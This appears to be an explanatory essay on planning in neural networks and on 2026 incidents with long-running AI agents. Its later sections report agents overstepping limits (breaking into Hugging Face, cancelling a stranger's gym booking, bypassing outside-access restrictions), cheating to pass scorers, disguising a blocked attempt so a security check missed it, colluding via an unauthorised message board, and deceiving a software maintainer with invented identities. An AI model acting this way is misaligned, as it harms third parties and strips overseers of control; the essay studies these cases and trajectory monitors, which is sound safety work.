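When the researchers erased the stored values in the 59 channels that hold routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they erased 37 randomly chosen route channels. When they multiplied the strength of the extending connections by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

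Directly changing the player's channels altered the action in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with at most 20.7 per cent with the earlier probe. The probe had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The player's channels affect the action only when the player isn't pushing a box. This may explain why Bush and colleagues could redirect the player so reliably, since the player first had to walk to the boxes in their levels.

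### Look-ahead in chess

In an earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network built for strong play, the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that suggests moves. The full engine searches through possible moves, but this network evaluates a position in a single pass. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

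The researchers' intervention, *activation patching*, uses the puzzle and a second board with one small difference that changes the best move. They run the network on both boards, then copy the activity for one square from the second run into the first. If the network's preferred move changes, the activity for that square held information the choice depended on.

The researchers patched the square where White's second move would land, after White's first move and Black's reply. In the tenth layer, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square reduced them by 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. This comparison excluded the altered square and the first move's landing square, because patching those has a large effect anyway.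 A probe identified where White's second move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues found that future moves guide a chess network's present move in puzzles chosen because rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it does, and that it processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the original tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concludes that learned priors override look-ahead. Finding look-ahead in a network is therefore not enough to predict its move.

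### Words chosen in advance

A language model produces text one token at a time, but a rhyming line has to lead up to a suitable last word. Anthropic's researchers studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model already represented possible rhymes at the line break, then wrote the second line to end in "rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

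These interventions show a planned word influencing the words before it, but only over one line. *What's the Plan?* (2026) calls the work on Claude qualitative and uses simpler methods that scale to many models. It reports that steering can change the rhyme a model produces or its answer to a question.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes a specific later word or concept and also shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". In tests of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the ability to plan in this sense grew with size. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. These results are a poor guide to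 how far ahead frontier models plan, because frontier models are much larger.

### Values that do not guide the action

Language-model agents often repeat actions that make no progress. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, asked whether this happens because the agents don't represent which action is better or because they don't use that information. They tested two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B in a simulated web shop and on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent sees only the neighbouring cells and has 24 steps to reach a goal.

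On the grid, they defined an action's value as minus the length of the shortest remaining route on the map seen so far. If going left leaves three steps and going right leaves five, the values are −3 and −5. They trained a linear probe to read these values from the model's activity, then compared the action the probe ranked highest with the one the model preferred.

The probe ranked the best action first while the model preferred a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of grid situations, depending on the model, and in 40 to 44 per cent of shop situations. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent of grid situations and 8 to 13 per cent of shop situations. Luo and colleagues call this gap *value-policy dissociation*.

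The probe also gave the right order when a detour was necessary, so it wasn't just reading the straight-line distance to the goal. But because it learned from 1,200 maps with correct answers, it might combine facts about the map in a way that the model never does. In that case, the model would represent the facts needed to compute a value, but not the value itself.

Adding the probe's own direction to the activity had little consistent effect on the model's choices. The researchers then measured how activity normally changes when the values of the available actions differ, and added that change instead. With this method, the smaller Qwen model's success on 100 test maps rose from 14 to 30 per cent. The other two models improved from 58 to 64 and from 59 to 68 per cent, which could be due to chance. The steered system also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's preferred valid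 move, which may account for some of the gain on the grid.

This result limits what a safety monitor could infer from a probe. A monitor might correctly read that going left is better and still wrongly predict that the agent will go left.

### From a plan to a goal

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) claim that the Sokoban network is a real mesa-optimiser, citing its planning process and a learned value that differs from the training reward. The reward falls by 0.1 with every step, but the activity along a route doesn't encode the route's length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

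Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether activity along a route counts as an objective that the network represents. The competition between routes resembles a search, but the preference for short routes comes from timing, not from a stored score. Researchers in the 2024 study looked for a separate value for each plan and found none, but they had low confidence in that negative result. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

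Even if the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser, its only known departure from the reward is in the route it takes. It still pushes boxes onto targets, as it was trained to do, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it has a goal beyond the current level.

An agent's beliefs can make its goal harder to identify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. The study therefore decodes a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity and judges the model's moves against that map. A move towards a wall may be a good one on the decoded map, in which case the error comes from the model's belief about the grid.

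To show that a network has a stable goal, researchers would have to change its representation of the goal instead of its plan for reaching it. The Sokoban network has channels that mark the targets. If moving a mark to an empty square made the network plan a route there, and this worked in many new levels, the mark would be part of what sets the network's goal. In a language model, the goal of writing a rhyme comes from the prompt. To provide evidence that the model has a goal of its own, researchers would have to find activity that represents the same aim under very different prompts, and show that changing this activity redirects the model's plans under all of them.

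## Observations of long-running agents on real systems

The networks in the previous section planned a few dozen moves of a puzzle or one line of verse. Companies now run language-model agents for hours or days on real computer systems. Outsiders learn about these agents' goals mostly from records of their actions and written reasoning.

### Task length is not planning horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *task time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR times people on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives agents the same tasks, and fits a curve to their successes. The curve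 can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the 12-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the 3-hour ones.

A task time horizon describes the difficulty of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. It also differs from the planning horizon H. An agent with a 12-hour task time horizon might plan ten commands at a time and replan hundreds of times before it finishes a task. Each time it replans, it can lose an instruction, keep a stale subgoal or find a forbidden shortcut. Longer tasks therefore give an agent more opportunities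 to depart from its objective, even if H stays the same.

METR's estimates of the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. METR warned with the Mythos Preview estimate that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since a program can score them and they need little background knowledge.

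Cheating makes the estimate harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 long tasks properly and passes 20 more by cheating. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 per cent if METR excludes those tasks.

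In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's May figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He reports that, at 80 per cent success, the length of tasks that models completed inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would suggest.

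### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for another way to proceed, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's rules asked entrants to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then posting its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method and later used it in record-breaking entries.

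This conduct could fit two meanings of an agent's "own objectives". If the Slack instruction had dropped out of the model's working record, its objective had drifted. If the model still had the instruction but gave the contest's rules priority, it was pursuing its task by forbidden means. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This makes drift plausible but doesn't establish what happened in the contest.

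In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised it so that the check no longer recognised it. The model described its purpose openly in its comments and reasoning, and did not hide what it was doing from its user.

OpenAI concluded that each step in such a run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. Suppose the coffee robot is allowed to borrow a key from reception, open a cupboard and carry a box to the loading bay. A guard who checks each action separately will allow all three, even if together they amount to stealing someone else's box.

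OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the *trajectory*, the whole series of actions so far, for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

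False alarms matter because misconduct may be rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains misconduct, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of those sessions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, it flags 9 of the 10 with misconduct and about 200 harmless ones. A user who checks an alarm will usually find nothing wrong, and may stop checking carefully. OpenAI says the first version of its monitor was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it does not give a false-alarm rate.

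OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. In another missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.

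The replay shows that the safeguards would have helped with failures OpenAI already knew about, but not how well they catch new kinds of failure. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action in the replay as it had originally. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. That statement covered the redeployed model, not the security tests OpenAI was running elsewhere at the same time.

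### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found a shared channel that served as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest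 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents were given exercises they could not solve in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board were among these. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden string by cheating, but they had read a description of ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would reject the string unless they had used the intended flaw. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get past this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

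Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their reasoning during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
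| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misrepresented some of the records.

On this evidence, the agents were mostly pursuing an assigned goal by harmful means. They were trying to pass the exercise and often wrote that Hugging Face was outside its scope, but their ethical doubts rarely limited what they did. A few agents refused to take part. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

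A wrongly learned goal may have contributed. Before the August reports, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classed the incident as both goal misgeneralisation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. OpenAI later found that one of the training runs behind the research model had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. Such training could teach an agent to seek a passing score by any route instead of solving the exercise. The CoinRun researchers separated two such goals by moving the coin. An exercise with no permitted solution also separates the goal of passing from the goal of solving the exercise properly, and many agents kept trying to pass. But they may also have seen no acceptable way to stop, and OpenAI now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

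Some agents' objectives also changed during the run. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, along with cheating for reward, persisting on seemingly impossible tasks and communicating without authorisation. One agent hesitated because an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a deadline. Another wrote that it had "diverged" from its exercise into work for the swarm. This is goal drift, but the new goal came from other agents' messages rather than from an error in the agent's own notes.

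The agents' search for credentials and infrastructure fits instrumental convergence, but their behavior fits its prediction of self-preservation less well. Agents with little computing budget left volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, because the results would help the others. An agent that had adopted the group's goal might do this, but OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate on some tasks, and the habit may have carried over to settings where OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate.

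OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these exercises. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well it would detect a new kind of misconduct. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product, so the same model can behave very differently depending on the instructions and software it runs with.

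The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, was limited to six days at OpenAI and seven agreed questions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to trace such conduct to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies work, which could take weeks or months. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot.

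### AISI's runs on the live internet

Later that month, AISI had an incident in its own tests, which it described in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 122 runs with live internet access, agents from seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed this access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The agents took 19 out-of-scope actions, which were aimed at real people and organisations.

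| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate for Mythos 5 is 21 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs are treated as independent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the table is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use.

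In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task, which is again consistent with pursuing an assigned goal by harmful means. As with ExploitGym, difficulty contributed to the behavior. In a number of runs, AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, so the agent believed no permitted solution existed. But in some runs it did so even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

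Unclear rules may have contributed, as in AISI's later simulated runs. They could explain why an agent went online, but they are a weaker explanation for inventing people to deceive a maintainer, even though nobody had told the agents not to deceive anyone. The agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, but AISI's evidence on this is mixed.

### A gym booking

The incidents described so far happened in tests or in a developer's own offices. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported an incident from ordinary use. A man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on websites and other services. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit.

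Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked whether the assistant could move him up. The assistant tried cancelling the first person's place, which worked and moved Andrew to third. He then asked it to restore the other customer's place, but it could not.

Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tested it by doing it. A planner with a good enough world model could have predicted the result without removing anyone. Without such a model, the agent should have asked before taking a step it could not undo. Its objective also lacked a maintenance goal of leaving other customers' bookings alone, so this is another case of an agent pursuing an assigned goal by harmful means. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), used the incident to illustrate *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets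 the literal objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. The agency advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review their actions.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others. ASD and Information Age both rely on the ABC's report. Many readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. He was reportedly using a Claude model, but nobody has said which one. OpenClaw's creator told Information Age that the latest leading models would usually refuse to behave this way.

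### Which incidents become public

These cases don't show how often agents misbehave. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were 58 per cent of those that found the message board, but only 3.5 per cent of all the agents if OpenAI had started 20,000, and 1.4 per cent if it had started 50,000. For the gym booking, nobody knows how many bookings agents made without incident in the same month.

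Which incidents become public also depends on which developers look for them. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and reported that Claude models had got out of their test environments on three occasions. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. The run of announcements that summer may therefore reflect developers searching for old incidents as well as a rise in new ones.

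Developers hold most of the records and decide what to release. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer may want to play down incidents that make its product look unsafe, or publicise those that make its model look powerful. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that companies like OpenAI have always had an interest in hyping what their systems can do. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the same agency that publicity is a less convincing explanation now that similar behaviour has appeared in other tests, including those of AISI, which does not sell models.

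### Rogue AI or loss of control

Thickstun accepts that agents pursue the objectives they are given in ways their operators did not intend, but cautions against treating every incident as evidence of "rogue AI". He says that nothing so far resembles the science-fiction story of a machine that rapidly becomes too intelligent for people to control. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports a related objection from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. She argues that calling the result "rogue" can hide people's decisions to build these agents to find security flaws and to put them in faulty or permissive environments.

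Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that the incidents deserve to be taken "extremely seriously". He suspects the behaviour is hard to remove by training, because it appears in models from several companies even though developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. He also thinks the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable. His concern is compatible with Mitchell's, because an agent with no agenda of its own can still do damage if it repeatedly uses unauthorised means to pursue the goal it was given.

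Yoshua Bengio goes further than any of them, arguing in his September 2026 essay on agents that lie, cheat and coordinate that such incidents already meet the conditions for a loss of control. The Hugging Face incident qualifies if the term requires only that agents take harmful actions nobody authorised while the people in charge are unaware of them. The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. AISI's agents were active for about three days before unusual network traffic led to their discovery.

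If the term requires that people can't regain control, none of these cases qualifies. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its alert, and OpenAI began stopping its agents on the same day as its alert. But stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. The gym's other customer still lost a place on the waiting list, and the contest entry meant only for Slack had already helped other people set records.
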